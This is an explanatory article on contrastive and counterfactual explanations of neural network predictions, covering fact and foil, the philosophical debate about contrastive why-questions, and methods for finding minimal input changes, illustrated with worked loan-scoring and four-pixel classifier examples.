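# Contrastive explanations of neural network predictions: why-not questions and minimal changes

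## What a network's prediction is and what a why-not question asks

A contrastive explanation of a neural network's prediction answers the question of why the network gave one output rather than another. A bank customer might ask why a credit model's output was a refusal rather than an approval, and an entomologist might ask why an image model labelled a photograph "bee" rather than "fly". The answer is often a small change to the input that would have altered the output. Research on such answers is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that looks for ways to make machine-learning outputs understandable to people. People can rarely read the answer directly from the network itself. The 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and going through them all is impractical, as AlRegib and Prabhushankar observe in *Explanatory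 Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022).

### From an input to a class

A classifier is a model that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. It works on features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as a loan applicant's income and savings or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats a classifier as a function from combinations of feature values to classes. One could in principle write this function out as a table with a row for every possible input, but for photographs the table would be impractically long. A neural network instead computes the class from the feature values using arithmetic.

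Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, explains the arithmetic for the simplest network, which has a single layer. The example network classifies a four-pixel image as a cat, chicken or dog. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The total is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Training sets the weights and biases beforehand by adjusting them step by step to reduce errors on images whose class is already known.

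If the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. That class is the network's prediction.

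The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the class it is compared with, and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. Chicken has a margin of 1.2 over cat, which makes it about 3.3 times as probable (e to the power 1.2). Its margin over dog is 1.9, which makes it about 6.7 times as probable.

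A perturbation is a change made to an input to see how the output responds. Darkening one pixel might shrink the margin over cat from 1.2 to 0.4, leaving the prediction as chicken. Darkening it further may push the margin below zero and switch the prediction to cat. The inputs where the two highest logits tie and the prediction switches form the decision boundary. With a single layer, the boundary between two classes is always flat, so it is a straight line with two features and a plane with three. Deeper networks pass the features through hidden layers, which are stages of intermediate calculation, before computing the logits. Their boundaries can curve, but the last step is the same.

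### A refused loan

A model with two features and one neuron (the basic unit of a network, here just a weighted sum plus a bias) is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 3 × income + 4 × savings − 12

and approves anyone whose score is above zero. Income and savings are in standardised units, so 0 stands for the average and 1 for one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, above it. An applicant at (1, 1) is better off than average on both counts. The score is 3 + 4 − 12 = −5, and the lender refuses.

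One score is enough for two classes, because only the difference between their logits matters. The score here is the logit of approval minus the logit of refusal, so refusal has a margin of 5 over approval, and the probability of approval is about 0.7 per cent. A score of zero corresponds to 50 per cent. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the classification threshold, the cut-off between the two predictions, as a value that a human chooses, so training does not set it. A lender that required a probability of 80 per cent would need a score of about 1.4, and would refuse some applicants whom a 50 per cent threshold would approve, even with the same weights.

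The applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me?" The lender could hand over the formula with the applicant's figures filled in. That would be a full explanation, because it shows how the model works and includes everything that affected the output.

The lender could also break the score into contributions of +3 from income, +4 from savings and −12 from the bias. A score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output is called an attribution. Here the attributions show what makes up the −5, but the answer is somewhat frustrating because both features counted in the applicant's favour and the whole shortfall comes from a constant that is the same for everybody. The signs also depend on the starting point. These figures measure income and savings from zero, which represents the average applicant. Measured from a successful applicant at (3, 2), whose score is 5, income contributes −6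 and savings −4.

A third reply is that you would have got the loan with savings of 2.3 instead of 1 and the same income. This answers the question of what would have had to be different for an approval. An income of 2.7 with the same savings would also have got you the loan, as would many combinations of smaller increases in both. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists "How", "Why" and "How-to" explanations separately from "Why-not" explanations, which account for the gap between a prediction and the outcome a user expected. These categories overlap, because a change that would have produced the expected outcome also accounts for that gap. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, distinguish more sharply between explaining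 a decision and showing how to change it. Their example is Alice, who wonders why the bank denied her mortgage and what she could do to get it next time. They write that "Your credit score was too low" would tell her why, whereas an altered set of details would tell her what to do without explicitly answering the "why". But "too low" already compares her score with what approval requires, and an altered set of details makes the same comparison with a number.

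The altered input does not show how the model combines the features. For example, a different model, 4 × savings − 9, does not use income, but it gives the applicant at (1, 1) the same score of −5 and would lead to the same advice about savings.

### Fact and foil

The standard terms for the comparison implied by "too low" are fact and foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation, takes them from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that occurred (P), and the foil is the alternative that did not (Q). A why-not question has the form "why P rather than Q?", or "why not Q?" for short. In the loan model, the fact is refusal and the only foil is approval. With three or more classes, one fact has several foils, and the answer depends on the foil.

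Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, works through a case with an invented classifier that sorts arthropods by five features:

| Class | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The answer to "Why bee rather than fly?" is that the animal in the image has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The answer omits the six legs because flies also have six. In the same table, if the foil is beetle, the number of eyes differs as well as the stinger and the wings, and if it is spider, all five features differ.

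The same is true of a network's arithmetic. In a single-layer classifier, the margin of P over Q is the sum over all features of (weight for P − weight for Q) × feature value, plus the difference between the two biases. A feature with equal weights for both classes does not affect the margin, however much it adds to either logit. For example, a pixel with weights of 2 for chicken, 2 for cat and −1 for dog has no bearing on "why chicken rather than cat?", but it adds three times its value to the margin of chicken over dog.

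A foil has no margin if it is not one of the network's classes, because the network computes logits only for those classes. In an imaginary dialogue in Miller's 2017 survey, a user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system labelled an image "spider" and not "octopus". The only possible reply is that the system classifies arthropods. Asking about such a foil amounts to asking why somebody chose those classes.

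AlRegib and Prabhushankar use a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, to illustrate how an explanation depends on the foil. For "why spoonbill?" they highlight the head and body. For "rather than a flamingo?" they highlight the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape, and for "rather than a fox?" the whole bird. They present these as toy examples, but Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues had already produced heat maps of this kind from working networks in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020). ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, has 1,000 classes, so each prediction has 999 foils, and they computed all 999 maps for a picture of a bull-mastiff. Most of the maps, including those for golf ball and minibus, highlighted the dog's face, but the map for boxer, a similar breed, highlighted the snout. The evidence is a handful of pictures that readers have to judge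 by eye, but it fits the arthropod table, where the closest foil also leaves the fewest differences to cite.

People often leave the foil unspoken. Miller's 2017 survey gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Users of AI products seem to do the same. Practitioners quoted in *Questioning the AI* (2020) reported that users tend to ask "why" after a surprise, which suggests that they mean "why not the result I expected?" The practitioners struggled with tools that answered only the plain "why". One criticized LIME, a program that produces simplified explanations of single predictions, because it could attribute a garment's poor sales forecast to the boot cut but not show whether a skinny cut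 would have made any difference.

The comparison can also be with something that really happened. Suppose a neighbour at (1, 3) got the loan, with a score of 3. The applicant may then ask why the lender approved the neighbour but refused them. Miller's 2018 paper separates this question from a "rather than" question because it compares two actual cases, with no imagined outcome. The answer is that the two have equal incomes but the neighbour has more savings.

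### "Contrastive" and "counterfactual"

Writers on XAI disagree on how to use the words "foil" and "counterfactual". Miller's 2017 survey distinguishes them most clearly. A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual, in the theory of causation, concerns a different cause and describes how things would have gone if some cause had been absent. For a network, the foil is therefore a different output ("approved"), and the counterfactual concerns a different input ("savings of 2.3").

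On this basis, a contrastive explanation is any answer to a why-not question, whatever method produced it. A counterfactual explanation is a contrastive explanation that gives an altered input for which the model's output would have been different. The bee-and-fly answer is contrastive but not counterfactual, because it lists differences without supplying an altered image. The heat maps of Prabhushankar and colleagues are also contrastive but not counterfactual, because they require no change to the image. *Why this and not that?* (2025) defines both kinds of explanation in formal logic and finds that the minimal reasons for an outcome are not always the same as the minimal changes that would achieve it. Some surveys relate the terms in a similar way. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists counterfactuals as one member of a wider contrastive class, and *Machine Reasoning Explainability*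 (2020) describes contrastive explanations that use counterfactuals.

Many papers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" for the same kind of explanation. Under the heading "Counterfactual explanations", *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that would alter a model's decision. In a footnote to *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) explain that they write "contrastive" where other XAI papers write "counterfactual", to avoid confusion with the statistics of causation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) objects that the words are not synonyms, although authors often use them interchangeably.

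Some researchers also use "contrastive explanation" more narrowly. Verma and colleagues use it only for statements that an input belongs to a class because certain features are present and certain others are absent. Ignatiev and colleagues use it for a minimal set of features for which some new values could change the prediction. For the refused applicant, "savings" alone is such an explanation, and so is "income" alone, without specifying a new value for either.

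## Contrastive explanation and full explanation

The refused applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", does not mention a foil, but it seems to make sense without one, and the lender's formula seems to answer it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a different kind of question from a contrastive one. Contrastivists hold that every explanation answers a "rather than" question, even when nobody states the contrast. Non-contrastivists hold that "why P?" is the basic question and that we can rewrite every contrastive question in terms of it. For anyone explaining a network, the issue is whether a contrastive explanation fully answers a narrow question or only partly answers a broader one.

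### Whether every why-question has a foil

The case for contrastivism rests on examples. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells the best-known one, which Alan Garfinkel published in 1981. A priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life.

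Bas van Fraassen's example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he did not throw the apple away. It does not explain why he chose that fruit, and it explains why Adam rather than Satan ate it only if we know that Satan was not hungry. Contrastivists conclude that the question does not specify what to explain until someone adds a foil. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, likewise argues from psychology that people explain an event by comparing it with a case in which it did not happen, so every why-question implies a contrast.

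Examples cannot prove that all explanations are contrastive, and Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick offered a counterexample. Someone who sees copper burning may want to know why there is a green flame without wondering why it is not red. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is simply the absence of a green flame. David-Hillel Ruben called this sort of rewording "a tedious pleonasm", and Gijsbers agrees that it adds nothing, because a foil should narrow down the alternatives and this one includes them all. But Gijsbers also thinks that a person who rejects every narrower foil is making a strange request, for an account of every way there could have failed to be a green flame.

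Non-contrastivists have tried to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones. In 1988, Dennis Temple read "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?" On this reading, to explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, we would explain why he ate it and why he did not throw it away. But when P rules out Q, "P and not Q" is equivalent to P, so every such foil would call for the same explanation. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, uses the Sutton example to show that different foils can call for different explanations. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons and use them.

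Ruben's own proposal adds the claim that P prevented Q. This fails when both could have happened. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and Jones does not. We can explain the contrast by saying that only Smith had syphilis, but, as Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Smith's illness did not protect Jones.

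In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) develops an account that is harder to dismiss. He interprets "why P rather than Q?" as "why P, given that either P or Q happened?" An argument by Peter Lipton illustrates the advantage of including this condition.

### Why a contrast can be easier to explain

Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

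1. A preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*.
2. The preference does not explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why Lipton went out at all.
3. If explaining "P rather than Q" included explaining P, then whatever explained the contrast would also explain P.
4. So explaining "P rather than Q" does not include explaining P.

This refutes Temple's and Ruben's proposals, since both make an explanation of P part of explaining why P rather than Q. Another non-contrastivist, John Carroll, rejected the premise about going out and insisted that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers gives a good answer to this by pointing out that a preference only ranks options, and a person can hate even the top one. If a voter loathed Clinton but disliked Trump more, that explains why they voted for Clinton rather than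 Trump, but not why they didn't vote for a third candidate. Similarly, if someone repeatedly stuck a knife into their own hand, the fact that fire would hurt more would not explain much.

Hitchcock's account survives because it takes for granted that Lipton saw one of the two plays, and the preference only has to settle which. The account has an exact form in terms of probabilities. As Sober states it, a factor X is relevant to "why P rather than Q?" if

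Pr(P | X and (P or Q)) ≠ Pr(P | P or Q),

where "or" means exactly one of the two. Say that the probability of *Jumpers*, given that Lipton saw one of these plays, is 0.5 before we know about the preference and 0.9 afterwards. The preference is then relevant, however rarely Lipton goes to the theatre.

Sober objects that the same preference lowers the probability of *Candide* from 0.5 to 0.1, so the condition holds for the foil as well as the fact. A factor can therefore be relevant to a contrast without explaining it. A taste for older plays that lowered the probability of *Jumpers* to 0.2 would also satisfy the inequality, but it would make the choice of *Jumpers* more puzzling. Sober also doubts that we should always assume "P or Q", since one can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without supposing that he had no other options.

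The idea of a licence to take something for granted is still useful without the formula. Gijsbers (2011) uses it in *Explanation and determination* to derive the rule that making the foil more specific never makes the question harder. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" is about one margin, while "why spoonbill?" is about 999 if it means "rather than any other class". An answer to the broad question includes an answer to the narrow one, but not the other way round.

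Lipton thought that a contrast could also be harder to explain than the fact alone. Kate's good essay might explain why she won a prize, but not why she won rather than Frank if his essay was good too. Gijsbers's thesis rejects this, I think successfully, because if Frank may also have written a good essay, then Kate's good essay does not explain even the fact that she won.

### The explanation that nobody can finish

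Gijsbers's 2018 paper uses this to reconcile the two camps. A contrastive explanation is a fragment of the full explanation of P, which we would get by combining the answers for every possible foil. Both camps can accept that, and then they disagree only about which of the two should be called an "explanation".

A full explanation of an ordinary event would be enormous. *Probability, explanation, and information* (Railton, 1981) calls it the "ideal explanatory text", which would set out the entire history of causes and laws behind the event. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, uses a car crash to show how far such a history extends. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all caused the crash, and each had its own causes, which eventually include the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the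 drink can agree about this whole history while picking out different parts of it. For Lewis, giving any information about that history counts as explaining.

The immediate causes of an event are not its full explanation, as Gijsbers shows with a case borrowed from Gerhard Schurz. You look out of a third-floor window and see a colleague fall past. Someone tells you that he was passing the fifth floor a second earlier, that gravity was acting on him and that nothing was in the way. Those causes were sufficient, but they only explain why he was falling rather than hovering between floors. You wanted to know why he was falling rather than safely inside, and even that question has no complete answer. Gijsbers lists six causes, including an old medical error and the absence of angels to catch him, and could have listed more.

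Shan doubts that the reconciliation leaves a distinction worth keeping, because if nobody ever gives a full explanation, one of the two categories is empty. This worry applies less to networks, because a computer can record every step between an input and an output. The record doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do, which would involve the training data and the people who collected it. But if we take the trained network as given, we can obtain a full explanation of its output.

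### Which causes make the difference

Lewis holds that a contrastive explanation of why P happened rather than Q gives information about the causal history of P that would not also have applied to the history of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of going to any of the other places.

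Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, considers a case in which Oxford also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. We could ask about invitations in general instead, but that test fails in the original case, where only Monash invited him. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the revised test rejects a good explanation.

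Lipton's alternative, the difference model, is based on John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares a case where something happened with a similar case where it did not. To explain why P rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. The Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford sent none. If Johnson took steroids, that explains why he rather than Christie won the race only if Christie did not. The model also fits the comparison between the refused applicant and the neighbour, where income is not part of the explanation.

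Lipton admits that the model is too simple. It needs a rule for what counts as a counterpart, since Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, and that has nothing to do with Oxford. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, note that people often explain events by things that did not happen, and there are many such things. Lipton also leaves open whether the missing counterpart must be something that would have caused Q.

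A more awkward problem for networks is that there may be no second case to compare. We can see that the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, without looking at another thermometer. Most questions about a prediction are similar, since they concern one photograph and a label it did not get. Lipton suggests that we are then asking how things would have had to be different beforehand for the outcome to be different. That question is too vague by itself, because Johnson could have lost in many ways. The foil that he lost to Christie narrows it. A comparison with a real case narrows it further, because we hold fixed whatever the two cases have in common.

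A counterfactual explanation of a network does much the same. The lender's figure of 2.3 for savings assumes that income stays at 1. The new savings are enough for approval only if everything else stays the same, and Lipton calls this kind of sufficiency "sufficiency on the cheap". Whoever gives the explanation must also choose how much to hold fixed.

Sober objects to the difference model for a different reason. If a coin lands heads rather than tails because it is heavily biased, the bias both produced the heads and prevented the tails, and there is no separate history with something missing from it. Networks are similar, since the same image and weights produce all the logits. Sober instead proposes that X explains "P rather than Q" if it adequately describes what caused P and prevented Q, and makes P more probable than Q. For a network that outputs its most probable class, the image and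 weights always meet this condition. But they make up the entire computation, so the condition does not help us choose which part to cite.

The condition does matter when chance is involved. Language models often pick each word by a weighted random draw. Suppose the cat, chicken and dog classifier did the same with its probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and drew "cat". Lewis holds that nothing can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, although we can say what led up to the outcome. Hitchcock considers this an untenable compromise and argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can explain contrasts between them. On Sober's condition, the image and the weights explain why the output was "cat" rather than "dog", which was less probable, but not why it was "cat" rather than "chicken".

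### Miller's definitions and the problem of several differences

Lipton's remaining question is what to say when fact and foil have several differences, some of which may work against each other. This is normal for a network, where two photographs differ in nearly every pixel.

Miller formally defines contrastive explanation using structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations that compute some of them from others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. In the loan model, income and savings are inputs, one equation computes the score, and another computes the decision. A trained network already has this form, so its equations are known.

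Miller builds on a definition of causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, some values are an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if changing those values (perhaps while holding other variables fixed) would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller set of them would do. Any part of an actual cause is a partial cause. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" is then a pair of settings for the same variables, such that:

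- the actual values are a partial cause of P;
- the alternative values would be a partial cause of Q in some hypothetical situation;
- the two settings differ on every variable in the pair;
- we could not add another variable and still meet these conditions.

Requiring that nothing can be added to the answer means it must list every difference that matters, so the answer to "why bee rather than fly?" includes both the stinger and the wings. Finding a minimal change instead means finding an alternative with the fewest or smallest differences. The two approaches can give quite different answers.

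Miller gives a separate definition for the question "why P for this case but Q for that one?" Its conditions are similar, but a second real case replaces the hypothetical situation. Gijsbers's thesis makes nearly the same distinction and treats the comparison of Smith with Jones as two ordinary explanations that apply the same generalisation. For two loan applicants, that means working through the formula once for each. Lipton sees less difference between the two kinds of question, because asking about Jones is often an indirect way of asking what would have been different about Smith.

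A list of differences may not be enough, as the loan model shows. The refused applicant at (1, 1) had a lower income and lower savings than the successful one at (3, 2). Raising the refused applicant's income alone to 3 would give a score of 1 and an approval, whereas raising savings alone to 2 would give −1 and another refusal. "Your income and savings were both lower" is true, but it omits that the difference in income would have been enough on its own.

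A successful applicant at (4, 0.5), with a score of 2, had less in savings than the refused applicant, so the difference in savings worked against the approval. Yet under the definition, savings of 0.5 are a partial cause of the approval, because savings of −1 would have led to a refusal. Savings of 1 are likewise a partial cause of the other applicant's refusal, because savings of 2.3 would have led to approval. The two values differ, so savings go on the list, and the refused applicant would hear that having more savings than the other person was part of the reason for the refusal. To avoid this, the definition would need a condition on the direction of each difference's effect.

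### A four-pixel test

We can use the small classifier to compare a full explanation, an attribution and two contrasts for the same prediction. Suppose its weights for cat, chicken and dog are 2, 2 and −1 for pixel 1; −1, 1 and 1 for pixel 2; 1, 0.5 and 2 for pixel 3; and −0.5, −0.1 and −0.2 for pixel 4. If the biases are zero, the following image produces the same logits as before. Each entry under a class is the pixel's brightness times its weight for that class.

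| Pixel | Brightness | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Chicken minus cat | Chicken minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The brightness values, the weights and the arithmetic are a full explanation of why the output was "chicken". An attribution map for chicken would show only the chicken column, with pixel 1 standing out at 1.6. That column is not enough to determine the prediction. If we changed the cat weights so that the cat logit rose to 3, the chicken column would stay the same but the output would be "cat". Similarly, Kate's good essay wins only if nobody else's is better.

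Pixel 1 contributes more than any other pixel to the chicken logit, but it isn't part of the answer to "why chicken rather than cat?" because it contributes equally to the cat logit. Pixels 2 and 4 favour chicken, and pixel 3 slightly favours cat. With dog as the foil, pixel 2 contributes equally to both logits instead, and pixel 1 accounts for more than the whole margin between chicken and dog.

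Leaving out shared causes keeps the answer short, but it can mislead a reader who takes it for a full explanation. Someone who saw only the comparison with cat might conclude that pixel 1 did not matter. If we black out that pixel, the logits become −0.6 for cat, 0.6 for chicken and 1.1 for dog, and the prediction switches to "dog". The contrast with cat was correct, and chicken still beats cat by 1.2, but that contrast did not cover dog.

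The two contrasts together do give that warning. Because there are only three classes, two contrasts determine every difference between the logits. The probabilities depend only on those differences, so for this image the two contrasts add up to a full explanation in the way Gijsbers describes.

In a deep network, the values from the last hidden layer replace the pixels in this table. Some may cancel between fact and foil, but each one that remains depends on earlier layers. A complete answer to "why P rather than Q?" may therefore be almost as long as the record of the whole computation, and just as impractical to read.

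Even a readable record might not help much. Lipton imagines a car owner who receives a complete derivation, from laws of nature and prior conditions, of why the car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes in it also keep the car running normally, so removing one might stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault.

A short contrastive explanation of a deep network's prediction usually has to leave out weak causes that favour one class, as well as the causes both classes share. If a heat map highlights only the snout for "why bull-mastiff rather than boxer?", readers can't tell from the map whether the rest of the picture counted equally for both breeds or favoured one of them too weakly to show up.

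## The smallest change that alters the output

Anyone with access to a model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered input, which is not possible with a heat map. Choosing a counterfactual is difficult because most predictions have endless valid ones. The refused applicant at (1, 1) would have got the loan with savings of 2.3, with an income of 2.7, or with both at 50. Most methods look for the nearest input that the model assigns to the foil, which turns the why-not question into an optimisation problem.

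### Searching with the weights held fixed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which is partly about European data protection law. To find the nearest input, they turned the training of a network around. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, x′, to solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

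Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, and y′ is the output we want instead. The squared term measures how far the output is from that target, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts compared with moving away from x. If x′ misses the target at all, increasing λ makes the total grow without limit, so maximising over λ rules out every such x′. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ with one value of λ, then increase λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

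The loan model shows this effect when f is the score, the target is 0 and distance is measured in a straight line. With λ at 0.01, the best x′ is the original input, because the distance term outweighs any gain from moving closer to the target. With λ at 0.1, the best x′ is 0.8 units away and scores −1, and with λ at 10 it is 0.998 units away and scores −0.01. The lender would still refuse all three, so the search needs a target slightly beyond the decision boundary or a final check for validity.

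*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) keeps the two-part formula but allows any measure of how far the output is from the target in place of the squared term. It gives cross-entropy, a standard training loss, as the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes.

Each step of the search follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature increases. For the loan score, those rates are the weights, 3 and 4. For a deeper network they vary with the input, but training algorithms already compute similar rates. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the network seemed to work equally well.

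### Why the search can miss the nearest change

In the loan model, the gradient always points towards the boundary, but a deeper network's score can rise and fall. Suppose savings start at 1. As they increase, the network's score first dips and then climbs above zero at 2. As they decrease, the score climbs steadily and passes zero at −2. Small steps from the starting point raise the score only if they reduce savings, so the search ends at −2, three units away, and misses an approval only one unit away. It has found a local minimum, a solution better than anything close to it but not the best overall.

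Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. Each extra start improves the odds of finding the nearest counterfactual but cannot guarantee that no nearer one exists. Some other methods can guarantee this by using general-purpose solvers for integer programming and similar problems. According to Verma and colleagues, these methods are limited to linear or piecewise linear models. Methods without access to gradients must try inputs instead, for example by sampling from increasingly large spheres around the original.

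Even with better engineering, finding a nearest counterfactual will probably remain hard in some cases. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that the task is NP-hard even when all features are yes-or-no and the classifier is a known logical formula. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but the task can be much easier for particular kinds of classifier, such as decision trees.

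### The smallest change to the loan application

The refused applicant needs 5 more points. With straight-line distance, the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so income and savings must change in the ratio of their weights, 3 to 4. A change of (3k, 4k) adds 9k + 16k = 25k to the score, so k is 0.2 and the change is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

If we add up the changes instead, (0.6, 0.8) has a size of 1.4, but raising savings alone by 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 is enough. This is the smallest change because a unit of savings adds 4 points and a unit of income adds only 3. A mixture is smaller by straight-line distance because that measure squares each change before adding, so one large change counts for more than two moderate ones.

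| Size measured by | Change in income | Change in savings | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (L2) | +0.6 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 0 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | +0.71 | +0.71 | 0.71 |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero, so approval requires a slightly larger change. One measure leads to advice about savings and the other two to advice about both features, and the model provides no basis for choosing among the measures.

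The choice of units can also change the explanation without changing any decision. Suppose the lender measures income in a unit ten times larger. The applicant's income becomes 0.1 and its weight becomes 30, so it still contributes 3 points. But one unit of income now adds 30 points, so the smallest summed change is to raise income alone by 5 ÷ 30 = 1/6. That equals 1.67 in the old unit, where the change to savings was smaller.

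Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes to these features that would give an average prediction. For a student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, the smallest change by straight-line distance was to a score of 31.2 and an average of 4.4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a big jump in the average counted as a small change. After the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, the smallest change was to an exam score of 33.0 with the same grade average.

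They also tried a summed distance with a different scaling:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |x′ − x| ÷ MAD

MAD is the feature's median absolute deviation, the median of how far each person's value is from the feature's median in the data. For incomes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the median is 2, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the MAD is 1. The standard deviation is about 4, almost entirely because of the income of 12. A larger unit shrinks the change and the MAD by the same factor, so the choice of unit no longer affects the distance between the original input and the changed one.

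The choice of scaling still affects which change counts as smallest. Both features in the loan model are already in standard deviations. Suppose a few wealthy applicants account for most of the spread in savings, so that the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.6 for income and 0.4 for savings. Raising income alone then has a size of 1.67 ÷ 0.6 = 2.8, and raising savings alone has a size of 1.25 ÷ 0.4 = 3.1. Raising income is therefore the smaller change when measured in MADs, although raising savings is smaller in standard deviations.

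### Fewer features, categories and pixels

A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features, which makes it easier to read. Minimizing the sum of the changes encourages sparsity, as the loan example shows, but does not guarantee it. If savings in that example could not go above 2, the applicant would also need a third of a unit more income. Wachter and colleagues used the summed distance on a network that predicted diabetes risk from eight measurements. Of the three explanations they print, two change only the insulin level and the third changes insulin and glucose.

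A more direct method is to count the changed features and ignore the amounts (the L0 measure). Changing savings to 2.3 and changing them to 50 then count as equally small changes, so the count needs a second measure. Another option is to find a counterfactual first and trim it afterwards. In the version that Verma and colleagues describe, the program restores features to their original values, starting with the smallest relative change, for as long as the prediction stays altered. From (1.5, 2.4), which scores 2.1, it could restore income to 1, which would lower the score to 0.6 and keep the prediction altered. From (1.6, 1.8) it could restore nothing, because that point is on the boundary.

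Categorical features need different treatment because there is no halfway point between renting and owning a home. In the law school experiment, race was recorded as 0 or 1, but the first search returned values such as 0.49 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. This soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 searches. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) instead builds the permitted values into an integer program, so every solution is a possible record.

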